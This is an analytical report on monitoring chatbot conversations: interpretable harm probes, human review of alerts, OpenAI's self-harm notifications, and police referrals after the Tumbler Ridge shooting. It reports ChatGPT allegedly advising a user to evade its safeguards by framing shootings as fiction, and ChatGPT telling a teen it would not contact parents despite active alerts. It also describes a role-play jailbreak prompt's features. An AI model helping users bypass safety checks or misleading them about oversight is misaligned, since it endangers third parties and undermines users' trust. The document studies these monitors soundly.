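Some of the rules make sense. The spam rule, for example, uses features for promotional offers and online loans. But the rule for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, which was right 80% of the time, includes a feature for financial growth and scientific findings and another for legal terms and evidence. Neither has an obvious connection to grammar. The feature descriptions may be wrong, or the rule may exploit a quirk of the data set. A reviewer could therefore follow every step of this rule and still not know whether to trust it.

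A display that shows only a few on-or-off features can also make conversations that need opposite decisions look identical. Spanioli and David measured this on tweets that people had labelled as sad or not sad. With eight features, 95% of the tweets had the same pattern as a tweet with the opposite label. With 128, only 0.2% did, but nobody can take in that many features for each alert. A short breakdown can therefore guide a reviewer to a passage, but the reviewer still has to read it.

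The rules beat the 16,384-feature probe by 2.6 percentage points on tasks that depend on which subjects appear in a text, such as spam detection, but trailed it by 5.6 points on tasks that depend on how statements relate to each other. Many middle-tier cases are of the second kind, because the subject is plainly sensitive and the doubt is about what the user wants to do with the answer.

The security company Zenity used features to explain the alerts of an existing probe. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside* describes a classifier that reads the activations of a small language model and labels each prompt malicious or harmless. For an invented prompt that used role play to get instructions for a bomb, the breakdown listed four features, among others:

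- chatbots giving incorrect or harmful answers
- attempts to make a model answer both normally and as an uncensored character
- requests to act as a robot
- questions about making explosives or dangerous chemicals

The list gives a fair idea of the prompt without revealing its text, which is its main purpose. An outside security team could use it to sort alerts without reading a customer's conversations. But the features come from an additional classifier that runs beside the main one, so they show what was present in the activations and not necessarily what made the main classifier raise the alarm. Zenity Labs also concedes that many features fire on each prompt and that some are irrelevant or hard to interpret.

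Zenity tested its classifier more strictly than most. It trained the classifier on 17 data sets, tested it on an 18th from a different source, and repeated this until each of the 18 had been the test set. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.7% or 6.8% of harmless business requests, depending on the threshold. Zenity considers this too high for the classifier to work alone and recommends using it as part of a cascade.

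### Questions a breakdown can and cannot answer

Suppose the tax-scam rule fires because a user asked for a threatening message from a tax office. The user could be a fraudster or someone preparing a course that teaches bank staff to recognise fraud. Either way, the same elements would activate on the same words. The table separates the questions a reviewer may have about this case.

| Question | What the breakdown provides | What else the reviewer needs |
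|---|---|---|
| Which rule fired? | The rule and its elements | Nothing |
| Where? | The tokens that crossed a threshold | The text around them |
| Is it a familiar false alarm? | A pattern to compare with earlier alerts | The outcomes of those alerts |
| What does the user intend? | At most a hint | The user's other conversations, job and explanation |
| Are the user's claims true? | Nothing | A check outside the conversation |
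| How much harm could follow? | The subject | Expert knowledge, and whether a victim exists |

The activations of a chatbot's model can reveal how it has interpreted a request, but the model has no information about the user beyond what the conversation contains. If the user lies convincingly, the activations may reflect the lie. GAVEL's element for building trust covers attempts to create "false credibility", but no detector can determine from a conversation whether a person claiming to be a tax officer is one.

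A breakdown could save reviewers the most time on familiar false alarms. For example, the tax-scam rule might often fire when a chatbot explains the penalties for late filing. The probes detect both elements in the same sentence, but no one demands payment. After dismissing 40 such alerts in a row, reviewers might be tempted to dismiss the next one unread, or to have software do it.

After forty harmless cases, the true share of harmful cases could still be as high as 7%, by the formula for certifying thresholds in the previous section. In the earlier cost example, with a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, review was worthwhile once the probability of harm reached 0.33%. To show with 95% confidence that the pattern falls below that limit, the team would need about 900 harmless cases in a row. Until then, it can use the pattern to read these alerts faster, but not to skip them. Alerts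 dismissed out of habit, as happens in a SOC, raise the count but are not evidence that the pattern is harmless.

### Scores and single words

A breakdown usually shows how strongly each probe fired, and a reviewer will probably read a score of 0.5 as an even chance. McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes' scores with labels from GPT-4o and found that the probes mostly underestimated the stakes. The scores matched the labels especially poorly in conversations about mental health, where the probes also ranked cases less accurately than most of the language models did.

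Reading every score as too low would be the wrong correction. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, and such conversations are rarer in real traffic, where a score that was too low in testing can still be far too high. A display could avoid the problem by replacing the score with a record of similar alerts, such as "12 of the last 400 were harmful". The students in the chemical-plant experiment had comparable information about each warning level and acted on it sensibly.

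People also disagree about what the probe is supposed to detect. In a summary of their work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that human labels matched GPT-4o's in 86.7% of cases but matched each other in only 77.6%. The human labelers disagreed this often even after the researchers had removed ambiguous cases, so some of the disagreement between reviewers and probes will be about the meaning of "high-stakes" rather than about the conversation.

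Highlighting helps most when a probe has reacted to a single word. McKenzie and colleagues' probe rated a message about using the emergency exit to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but rated it as low-stakes without the word "emergency". A reviewer who saw that word in red would understand the mistake at once.

Individual words can also cause a probe to miss a real problem. For each token, McKenzie and colleagues display how strongly it suggests high stakes and how much weight the probe gives it. In one example, "jammer" (a device that blocks radio signals) suggested high stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and rated the message low-stakes. Jokes and phrases such as "responsible money laundering" could mislead it in the same way. Reviewers wouldn't normally see these cases, because they score too low to raise an alert, but the display would help a team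 that rechecks a sample of passed conversations.

Researchers call this reliance on surface clues shortcut learning. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, attribute it partly to how probes learn. Training usually gives most of the weight to a few high-scoring tokens. In biology and chemistry, experts use the same terms as people with harmful aims, so a probe that relies on a few terms will flag both. Adding more harmless expert conversations to the training data had not solved this.

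To fix this, the researchers require evidence from several places. The probe averages its scores over every stretch of 16 tokens and then averages the eight highest results, so one alarming term counts for less. During training, the researchers also penalise sharp spikes in harmless conversations. On biology-related tests at a false positive rate of 1%, the new probe improved recall by about 36% over strong earlier designs. For a reviewer reading a display, an alert that rests on one word likewise deserves less trust than one that builds over several paragraphs, although a short request for something dangerous may contain only one telling phrase.

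### Three probes or one signal

Whether three red bars in a breakdown are stronger evidence than one depends on how much the probes overlap. The strength of a probe's evidence is its likelihood ratio, the share of harmful conversations it flags divided by the share of harmless ones. If a probe flags 50% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones, a flag from it multiplies the odds of harm by 10.

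If three such probes are independent, their ratios multiply:

odds after the alert = odds before × 10 × 10 × 10

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds that a conversation is harmful rise from 1:9,999 to 1,000:9,999, a probability of about 9%. Independence here means that among harmless conversations, a false alarm from one probe doesn't make false alarms from the others more likely, and that the same holds for correct alarms among harmful conversations. If all three probes react to the same word, they count as one probe, and the probability is only 0.1%. The table gives the numbers for a million conversations, 100 of them harmful.

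| Relation between the probes | Harmful, flagged by all three | Harmless, flagged by all three | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 12 or 13 | 125 | 9% |
| Two repeat each other, one is independent | 25 | 2,500 | 1% |
| All three repeat one signal | 50 | 49,995 | 0.1% |

The reviewer would see the same screen in every row. Under the example costs, with a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, a case with a 9% probability of harm is clearly worth reviewing, and one with a 0.1% probability isn't.

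The elements in GAVEL's tax-scam rule can overlap. The definition of threatening includes intimidation with legal or tax consequences, so a single sentence about fines for unpaid tax may set off two elements. One network also detects all 23 elements from the same activations, which makes shared mistakes more likely. In Zenity's example, the robot and uncensored character features might likewise reflect one role-play request.

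Rozenfeld and colleagues found tokens with several active elements in 54% of the harmful conversations that GAVEL detected. They conclude that the detector can recognise concepts that occur together, even though it learned each one separately. This is useful for the rules, but the result doesn't show how often the elements' errors coincide.

An operator can test whether probes are independent by running them on harmless traffic. If three probes each flag 5% of harmless conversations and are independent, all three should flag the same conversation about 125 times in a million. If they do so 20,000 times in a million, a reviewer should not treat their flags as three separate pieces of evidence. The display could group the probes under one heading, or show the measured probability of harm for the whole combination. Measuring that probability also requires labelled harmful cases, which are scarce.

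### Explanations and human judgement

Even an accurate breakdown helps only if people make better decisions with it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations of an AI's advice improve people's decisions. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

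Advice from the AI improved the participants' decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Highlighted words in a probe display look much like the ones in this experiment, so they could have the same effect.

Even a small effect of this kind can outweigh the benefit. The middle tier on the invented day contained 35 harmful conversations and 1,000 harmless ones. Suppose a breakdown makes reviewers confirm 95% of the harmful ones instead of 90%, but also 20% of the harmless ones instead of 10%. On average, they would catch 1.75 more harmful conversations and wrongly confirm 100 more harmless ones. If a miss counts as 1,000 units of harm and a wrongful action as 20, as in the earlier example, the breakdown prevents 1,750 units of harm and adds 2,000. If confirmation leads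 to a police report and a wrongful report counts as much as a miss, the added harm is about 57 times the harm prevented.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses occurred in tasks where people chose between options. Explanations made no significant difference.

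The meta-analysis also found that combining people with AI tended to help where people alone did better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI alone did better. This is some reason for optimism about the middle tier if it contains cases that probes classify badly and reviewers judge well, such as jokes or fiction. There is less reason for optimism in specialised subjects. A reviewer without training in virology who overrules a good classifier may make the result worse, even with a breakdown.

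Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tried a different division of labour for content moderation in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. Participants wrote keyword rules that defined when a model's decision to flag a comment could stand, rather than judging comments one at a time. A randomised experiment tested the rules on comments like those in the model's training data and on comments from another site. The results suggested that people can improve a model's performance in this way. The method suits a probe breakdown well because a reviewer who notices that "emergency exit" keeps causing false alarms can propose a rule for all such alerts, and the team can test it on past cases before using it. Reviewers also have time to think about a rule, which they don't have when working through a full queue.

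None of these experiments used probes, and no published study appears to compare reviewers' decisions with and without a probe-level breakdown. Rozenfeld and colleagues measured their detector's accuracy but not how people use its display. Spanioli and David acknowledge that they have not tested whether practitioners understand their rules better than the largest weights of an ordinary probe. The claim that breakdowns help reviewers is therefore supported only by plausible arguments and examples.

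A useful experiment would randomly give reviewers either the conversation alone or the conversation with a breakdown, and measure their misses, false confirmations and time. It would have to include misleading breakdowns, since those are the most likely to cause harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false confirmations from 10% to 15%, it would need about 700 decisions on harmless cases in each group, and more if each reviewer made many of them. Another version could ask reviewers to decide before and after seeing the breakdown, to measure how often it changes a right answer into a wrong one.

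### Activations turned into text

Newer tools replace the coloured words and bars with sentences. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. A reviewer could ask such a tool whether the chatbot treats a request as fiction, even if no one had trained a probe for fiction. This removes a weakness of GAVEL and similar systems, which can only show concepts that someone thought of in advance.

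A tool's written answer is harder to check than a highlighted word. A reviewer who sees "emergency" highlighted can tell that the probe flagged it by mistake. If a tool reports that the chatbot believes the user is planning a poisoning, the report may reflect the activations, or it may only be a plausible guess. It also doesn't point to a passage in the conversation unless the designers add that feature. If highlighted words can lead people to accept wrong advice, a fluent sentence might do so more easily.

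In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A middle-tier reviewer can therefore treat a text readout as a reason to look more closely at a conversation, but not as sufficient grounds for suspending an account or calling the police.

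## Self-harm alerts with a one-hour review target

Since May 2026, adults who use OpenAI's ChatGPT have been able to choose a person for the company to alert if the user seems to be at risk of suicide. Parents of teenagers have had similar alerts since September 2025. A reviewer checks each self-harm alert before it goes out. Even a correct decision can come too late, so OpenAI aims to finish the check in under an hour. That is far slower than the real-time filters on Claude and Gemini, but the check doesn't delay the chatbot's answers.

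### How an alert reaches a friend or parent

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps for adults:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. Software detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
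4. A "small team of specially trained people" reviews the case.
5. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact gets a short email, text message or app notification. It gives the general reason and links to advice, but quotes nothing from the conversation.

This alarm has no tier that alerts an outsider automatically, however high the score. In step 3, OpenAI sends the user a notice as an interim response while the case waits for a reviewer. A mistaken notice does little harm, so OpenAI can send it on weaker evidence than it would need to message a friend.

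Alerts to parents work in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, they cover self-harm and disordered eating, and reviewers check both. OpenAI may also notify parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violent conversations, though the review process for these cases may differ. Alerts are on by default once a parent and teenager link their accounts, but they may not cover the first few hours. At the 2025 launch, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that alerts would probably arrive hours after a worrying conversation, so the one-hour target is an improvement, at least as a stated goal.

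OpenAI does not say whether reviewers read the whole conversation or only the part that set off the alert. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* says warning signs can be "subtle, spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations", so a reviewer who saw only one message would often miss them.

### Missing figures and a disputed test

OpenAI says it "strives" to meet the one-hour target but does not say how often it succeeds. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* (Torney and Radesky, August 2026) lists other unknowns: how many families have linked their accounts, how long alerts take to reach parents, and how often the system fails to send one. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). The company admits that false alarms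 happen but has not said how many.

The best outside evidence comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media. For the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers posing as teenagers opened more than a dozen accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They then talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder for five minutes to an hour, but no parent received an alert.

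OpenAI disputes the result, saying that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The institute checked and found that some links were less than the required three hours old and others were older, but it does not say how many were older. If there were six, getting no alerts would still be consistent with a system that catches up to 39% of such conversations. Even 39% would be low recall for explicit statements.

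In longer tests, which ran for weeks and covered hundreds of prompts, parents received four alerts. One came three hours after the first serious disclosure, another came three days after it, and two came within an hour of testing on the topic. The institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a single conversation is. But the software may have flagged some of the shorter conversations too, and reviewers may have dismissed them. Parents see only the final alert, so outside testers cannot tell which stage failed.

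The delays don't show how long the reviews took either, because the institute measured them from the first serious disclosure, which may not be the message that triggered the alert. The alerts also didn't include the time of the conversation. Adding it would help testers, and parents could see whether the danger arose ten minutes ago or yesterday.

### Why ten reviewers are too few

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*. NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If 1% of a million such users had a contact and each set off one alert a week, the reviewers would get about 60 alerts an hour.

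Suppose each alert takes ten minutes to review. One reviewer can handle six an hour, so ten can handle 60. If an average of 60 alerts arrive each hour, ten reviewers are too few because the alerts arrive unevenly. Reviewers who are idle for five minutes can't use that time later, when ten alerts arrive together, so the queue tends to grow.

Erlang C, a standard model for staffing call centres, estimates how long cases wait. Let a be the number of arrivals per hour times the length of a review in hours, here 60 × 1/6 = 10, and let c be the number of reviewers. The probability that an alert has to wait is:

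P(wait) = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + X), where X = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a)

With eleven reviewers, this is 0.68. The average wait, counting alerts that do not wait at all, is then:

average wait = P(wait) / (hourly capacity − hourly arrivals) = 0.68 / (66 − 60) = 0.11 hours, or about 7 minutes

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait | Decisions that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
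| 10 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| 11 | 91% | 7 minutes | 1.3% |
| 12 | 83% | 2 minutes | 0.4% |
| 13 | 77% | 1 minute | 0.3% |

The one-hour target is achievable only with at least eleven reviewers, and even with eleven, about 18 of the day's 1,440 alerts would miss it. A twelfth reviewer would cut the wait by two-thirds, but a thirteenth would add little.

In the model, alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, review times vary randomly with an average of ten minutes (following an exponential distribution), any reviewer can take any alert, and reviewers work in order of arrival without breaks. Real teams are less flexible. For example, a reviewer who reads only English can't take an alert in Korean, and splitting the alerts into several small queues requires more reviewers than keeping one large queue.

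The model's result is also in seats, not employees. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Eleven seats take at least 47 people, not counting cover for holidays, illness and training. If the team reviewed one alert a week for each of the million users in NPR's estimate, it would need about 1,000 seats and more than 4,000 people. Limiting the service to people who have set up a contact also limits the workload.

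### When alerts rise by half

Suppose alerts rise from 60 to 90 an hour, perhaps after a celebrity's suicide or because more people talk about their distress at night. Eleven reviewers can handle 66 an hour, so the backlog grows by 24 an hour. After two and a half hours, 60 alerts are waiting. A new alert then waits about 55 minutes for a ten-minute review, so the decision comes more than an hour after the alert.

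The delay continues after the surge ends. When arrivals return to 60 an hour, the team can review only six more alerts an hour than arrive, so a backlog of 60 takes ten hours to clear. A team staffed for the daily average could therefore spend much of every day clearing the previous night's backlog.

Increasing the number of reviewers on duty from eleven to sixteen would bring the average wait back to about seven minutes. However, staffing the five extra seats would take at least 21 more people, and at the normal alert rate the reviewers would be busy only 63% of the time. On-call reviewers would cost less, but they would need to be already trained and able to start within about two hours. If the existing eleven reviewers sped up to seven minutes a case, they could handle 94 alerts an hour, but they would probably make more mistakes.

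Raising the threshold adds nothing to wages. Returning to the normal load would mean dropping 30 of the 90 alerts an hour. If 5% of the dropped alerts concerned someone in real danger, three such people would go without a review every two hours. The team's records would still show that it met its target, because dropped alerts have no review time.

Ranking alerts by urgency changes who waits without adding capacity. If the 30 most urgent alerts an hour go first, they wait less than two minutes on average, even during the surge. The other 60 share the remaining capacity of 36 an hour, and they start to miss the target after an hour and a quarter instead of after more than two hours. How much harm these longer waits do depends on how well the software ranks. In one of the institute's test scripts, an invented 14-year-old begins by talking about a breakup and only later asks for help ending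 her life. A system that ranked the case only on its opening messages would leave it near the back of the queue.

A long queue doesn't slow an automatic interim response, but the response has to appear when someone needs it. Psychiatrists advising the institute picked out 201 test prompts that called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT gave a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical resource in reply to 77% of them before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and 74% after. For suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. Yet 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD got a crisis resource that the experts considered unnecessary. Teenagers who see many needless referrals may stop reading them, as people do with other alarms that are mostly false. OpenAI told Fried that, according to its own larger dataset, more hotline resources reached under-18s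 in this period. Both findings could be true, since a rising total may include many needless referrals.

A stronger interim response would be to notify the contact automatically once an alert had waited, say, 45 minutes. If 24 alerts an hour waited that long and 30% were correct, about seven contacts an hour would get a timely warning and 17 would get a false one. OpenAI has ruled out automatic notification for Trusted Contact by promising that a human will review every notification.

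For a short surge, it is probably best to rank alerts by urgency and send the user a message, because the less urgent alerts still get reviewed later. If the surge comes every night, the backlog never clears for long, and the team needs more people on that shift.

### False alerts, delay and privacy

In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes alert parents when there is no real danger, because it considers a needless warning better than silence when a teenager may need help. The cost rule supports this if a false alert does little harm. If the harm of a miss is set at 1,000 and that of a false alert at 20, as in the earlier example, an alert is justified once the probability of danger reaches 2%. If the harm of a false alert is set at 200, that threshold rises to 17%.

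The harm an alert can do depends on who receives it. A tester posing as a 14-year-old girl with an abusive father wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Adults choose their own contact, but a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. OpenAI does not say whether reviewers may withhold an alert because the parent is part of the danger.

The privacy rules make false alerts harder to recognise. Parents and contacts don't see the conversation, so they have to ask the person about it. If the answer is "I'm fine", they can't tell a false alarm from a denial, and OpenAI gets little reliable information about its errors. But sharing transcripts would expose far more than the warning requires, and might stop people from talking openly. In Axios's *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025), OpenAI's head of youth wellbeing, Lauren Jonas, said the company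 wanted to balance teenagers' privacy against other concerns. Teenagers can unlink their accounts at any time, but OpenAI notifies the parent.

ChatGPT tells adults that OpenAI may contact someone, but OpenAI's descriptions of the parental alerts don't mention a similar warning for teenagers. In one of the institute's tests, ChatGPT told a linked 16-year-old's account that it would not contact the parents, although alerts were on. A teenager who relied on that assurance could feel deceived when their parents received an alert, and might not confide in anyone the next time.

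The one-hour target also covers only the review. The contact still has to notice the message and reach the user, and OpenAI warns that this may not happen right away. It tells anyone worried about someone's immediate safety to call emergency services or a crisis line. Some AI mental health apps for teenagers are faster. In the institute's tests, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. The institute accepts that a much larger, global product may need a different mechanism.

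The most acute suicidal crises typically pass within 24 to 48 hours, according to an experts' letter quoted in *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”*. An alert that arrives after an hour could therefore still help during most of the crisis, while one that arrives after three days would usually come too late. But the risk may be highest just after someone writes to ChatGPT, when only the automatic response can reach them.

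The clinical case for these notifications is indirect. Social connection protects against suicide, and OpenAI's announcement quotes the head of the American Psychological Association in support. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in her focus groups, who had experienced suicidal thoughts, wanted to choose a contact in advance while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people who believe they are a burden to others. None of this evidence measures whether notifications prevent suicide attempts or how often they make matters worse.

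Many people at risk may not have named a contact for OpenAI to notify. When an NPR producer set up a new account, ChatGPT did not mention the option to add one, and when she asked about it, ChatGPT first suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature also did not work in voice conversations. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said that ideally all users would be offered the feature before an emergency. That would protect more people, but more contacts would also mean more work for the reviewers.

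## Violent conversations and the decision to call the police

When a ChatGPT user seems likely to hurt someone else, OpenAI may tell the police. A mistaken police report can do much more harm than a needless message to a friend or parent, so the company wants stronger evidence before it contacts the police. In June 2025 it decided that the evidence about one user was too weak to report her. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

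### The account that OpenAI banned

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed the outline of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral, because it had found no "credible and imminent planning".

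The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but discovered this account only after her name became public. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at home on 10 February 2026. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself.

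The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided against it. O'Leary confirms the human review but does not mention a debate. The American magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional. If she did, reviewers would have found it harder to tell whether she was planning an attack or writing fiction.

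OpenAI has since described the conversations in court. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company counts over 1,800 refusals by ChatGPT and over 500 suggestions that she seek professional help. OpenAI cites these numbers in its defence, but they may also be evidence of a missed signal. One refusal means little, but hundreds of refusals to the same person would stand out if alarms were based on whole accounts instead of single messages. The strength of the signal depends on what she had asked for and how the refusals were spread over the two accounts.

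### The step after a ban

In June 2025, software detected the account and people read it, though detection later failed with the second account. The dispute is over the threshold for referring a case to the police rather than only banning the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current three-stage procedure.

| Stage | What OpenAI decides | Possible results |
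|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Does the activity look dangerous or against the rules? | Pass, or send to a reviewer |
| First review | Did the user break a rule, or might the user become violent? | Dismiss, ban or escalate |
| In-depth investigation | How serious is the risk, judged by structured criteria? | Refer to the police if harm is imminent and credible |

The first reviewers can see the conversation around a flagged message and relevant behaviour over time. Only a small share of cases reach the third stage.

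Reviewers only have to establish what a user wrote to ban them, whereas a referral to the police requires predicting what the user will do. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban and can restore an account, but it can't take back a name it has given to the police.

A ban is also a weak way to prevent violence. It takes away one tool, and the company can no longer see what the user is thinking. The user can open a new account, as Van Rootselaar did, or go to a competitor. OpenAI told the court that after ChatGPT gave a series of more guarded answers, she wrote that she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

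OpenAI has recently announced milder responses. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. OpenAI already tells parents with linked accounts when their teen is banned for violence. But adults can name a trusted contact only for self-harm concerns, so if an adult seems dangerous to others, the police are still the main outside body OpenAI can turn to.

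### Target, means and timing

When the *Wall Street Journal* asked why OpenAI had not called the police, a spokeswoman said a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". By the time of O'Leary's letter, the company had made its criteria more flexible to allow for users who may be about to commit violence but never discuss the target, means and timing in a conversation. Mental health and behavioural experts also help assess difficult cases.

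O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. That is the only public indication of how far the threshold has moved. The official wording has hardly changed, and OpenAI still speaks of an "imminent and credible risk", but reviewers now accept different evidence of such a risk.

An invented example shows what such a change can do. Suppose reviewers see 8 users who are planning an attack and 10,000 who are not. Each planner has a 50% chance of mentioning a target, a 50% chance of mentioning a means and a 50% chance of mentioning a time. For the others, who may be writing fiction or venting, each chance is 5%. Whether a user mentions one of these details doesn't affect the chance of mentioning another.

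| A referral requires | Planners referred (of 8) | Harmless users referred (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| All three details | 1 | 1 |
| At least two | 4 | 73 |
| At least one | 7 | 1,426 |

Requiring two details instead of three catches four times as many planners but reports almost 60 times as many harmless people. O'Leary didn't say whether the old criteria had strictly required all three, and real reviewers also weigh tone, history and detail. Reviewers would need good judgement to avoid most of the increase in reports of harmless people.

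OpenAI had begun to revise its criteria several months before the letter, so probably before the shooting. When a company lowers a threshold, it has an obvious reason to review past cases that fell just short of the old one. O'Leary did not say whether anyone reviewed the accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. If someone had done so in time, the June account might have come up again.

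### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, a little more than two a day. If ChatGPT had 800 million users, that would be about one referral for every four million. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not disclose the countries and agencies involved, the number of arrests or charges, the totals for earlier quarters, or the number of users or conversations behind the referrals.

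Without those figures, 200 could describe a very good system or a very bad one.

| Real plots discussed on ChatGPT | Real plots among the 200 referrals | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 10% | 80% |
| 1,500 | 150 | 75% | 10% |

In the first row, OpenAI catches most plots but reports 180 people who planned nothing. In the second, most of its reports are right, but it misses 1,350 plots. The missing totals for earlier quarters would show whether the more flexible criteria led to more referrals.

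OpenAI says the referrals help disrupt violent plots, and it links to two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and orders to stay away from his son. His detention must have begun around 20 June, so this referral was not one of the 200. The other report concerns a cyberstalking case in Florida. The OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) describes what may be the same case, in which a man wrote a detailed plan to murder his former girlfriend.

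Even full data on outcomes would be hard to interpret. If the police visit someone who then does nothing, they may have prevented an attack or troubled an innocent person. An arrest doesn't prove that the person was dangerous, either. The farmer's lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If OpenAI left out the replies, investigators had less context than its reviewers and could not tell, for example, whether the chatbot had encouraged him or whether the messages were part of a story.

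The company does publish other counts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports that governments made 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, or about 14 a quarter. OpenAI now volunteers information roughly 14 times as often as governments made those requests. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027 and covering the second half of 2026, but has not committed to publishing error rates or referrals by country.

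### Anthropic's reports to the police

Anthropic also refers users to the police. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Florida woman who allegedly told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Investigators say Anthropic monitors conversations for key phrases and threatening content, and that these statements went to human reviewers because of their severity. The reviewers told the police. By 30 September deputies had arrested her at home, and she faced a felony charge.

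According to reports, her messages mentioned a target and a means but not a time. The whole sequence took at most four days, though it isn't publicly known how much of that time Anthropic's review took. Four days would be slow for a self-harm alert, which OpenAI aims to review within an hour, and could be too slow for someone who already has a weapon.

The woman told deputies that she uses AI like a "diary", and she may never have meant to act. The charge covers written threats of a mass shooting, so a conviction would establish that she made a threat but not that she planned to carry it out. Measuring the precision of referrals by counting convictions therefore requires distinguishing threats from plans.

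Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data with the police when reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". That is broader than OpenAI's standard because it includes property and does not require the harm to be imminent. But the policy only sets out what Anthropic may do, and its reviewers may apply a stricter test. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) quotes Tom's Hardware as saying that Anthropic's report on government requests leaves out referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative. That report lists no emergency requests from the police for the second half of 2025.

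Anthropic seems to call the police on weaker evidence when its own staff are the target. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counts at least nine police reports in 2026 about threats to the company's employees and offices. Five concerned threats in Claude conversations, and Anthropic handed over identifying information even when its security staff doubted the threat was credible. Many employers would do the same, since they are responsible for their staff's safety. But a user who makes a vague threat against Anthropic may be more likely to be reported to the police than one who makes the same threat against a school.

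### How likely an attack has to be

The employees who wanted to call the police in June 2025 were asking for a lower threshold, and so are the victims' families, who accuse OpenAI of negligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he is "deeply sorry" that the company did not alert the police.

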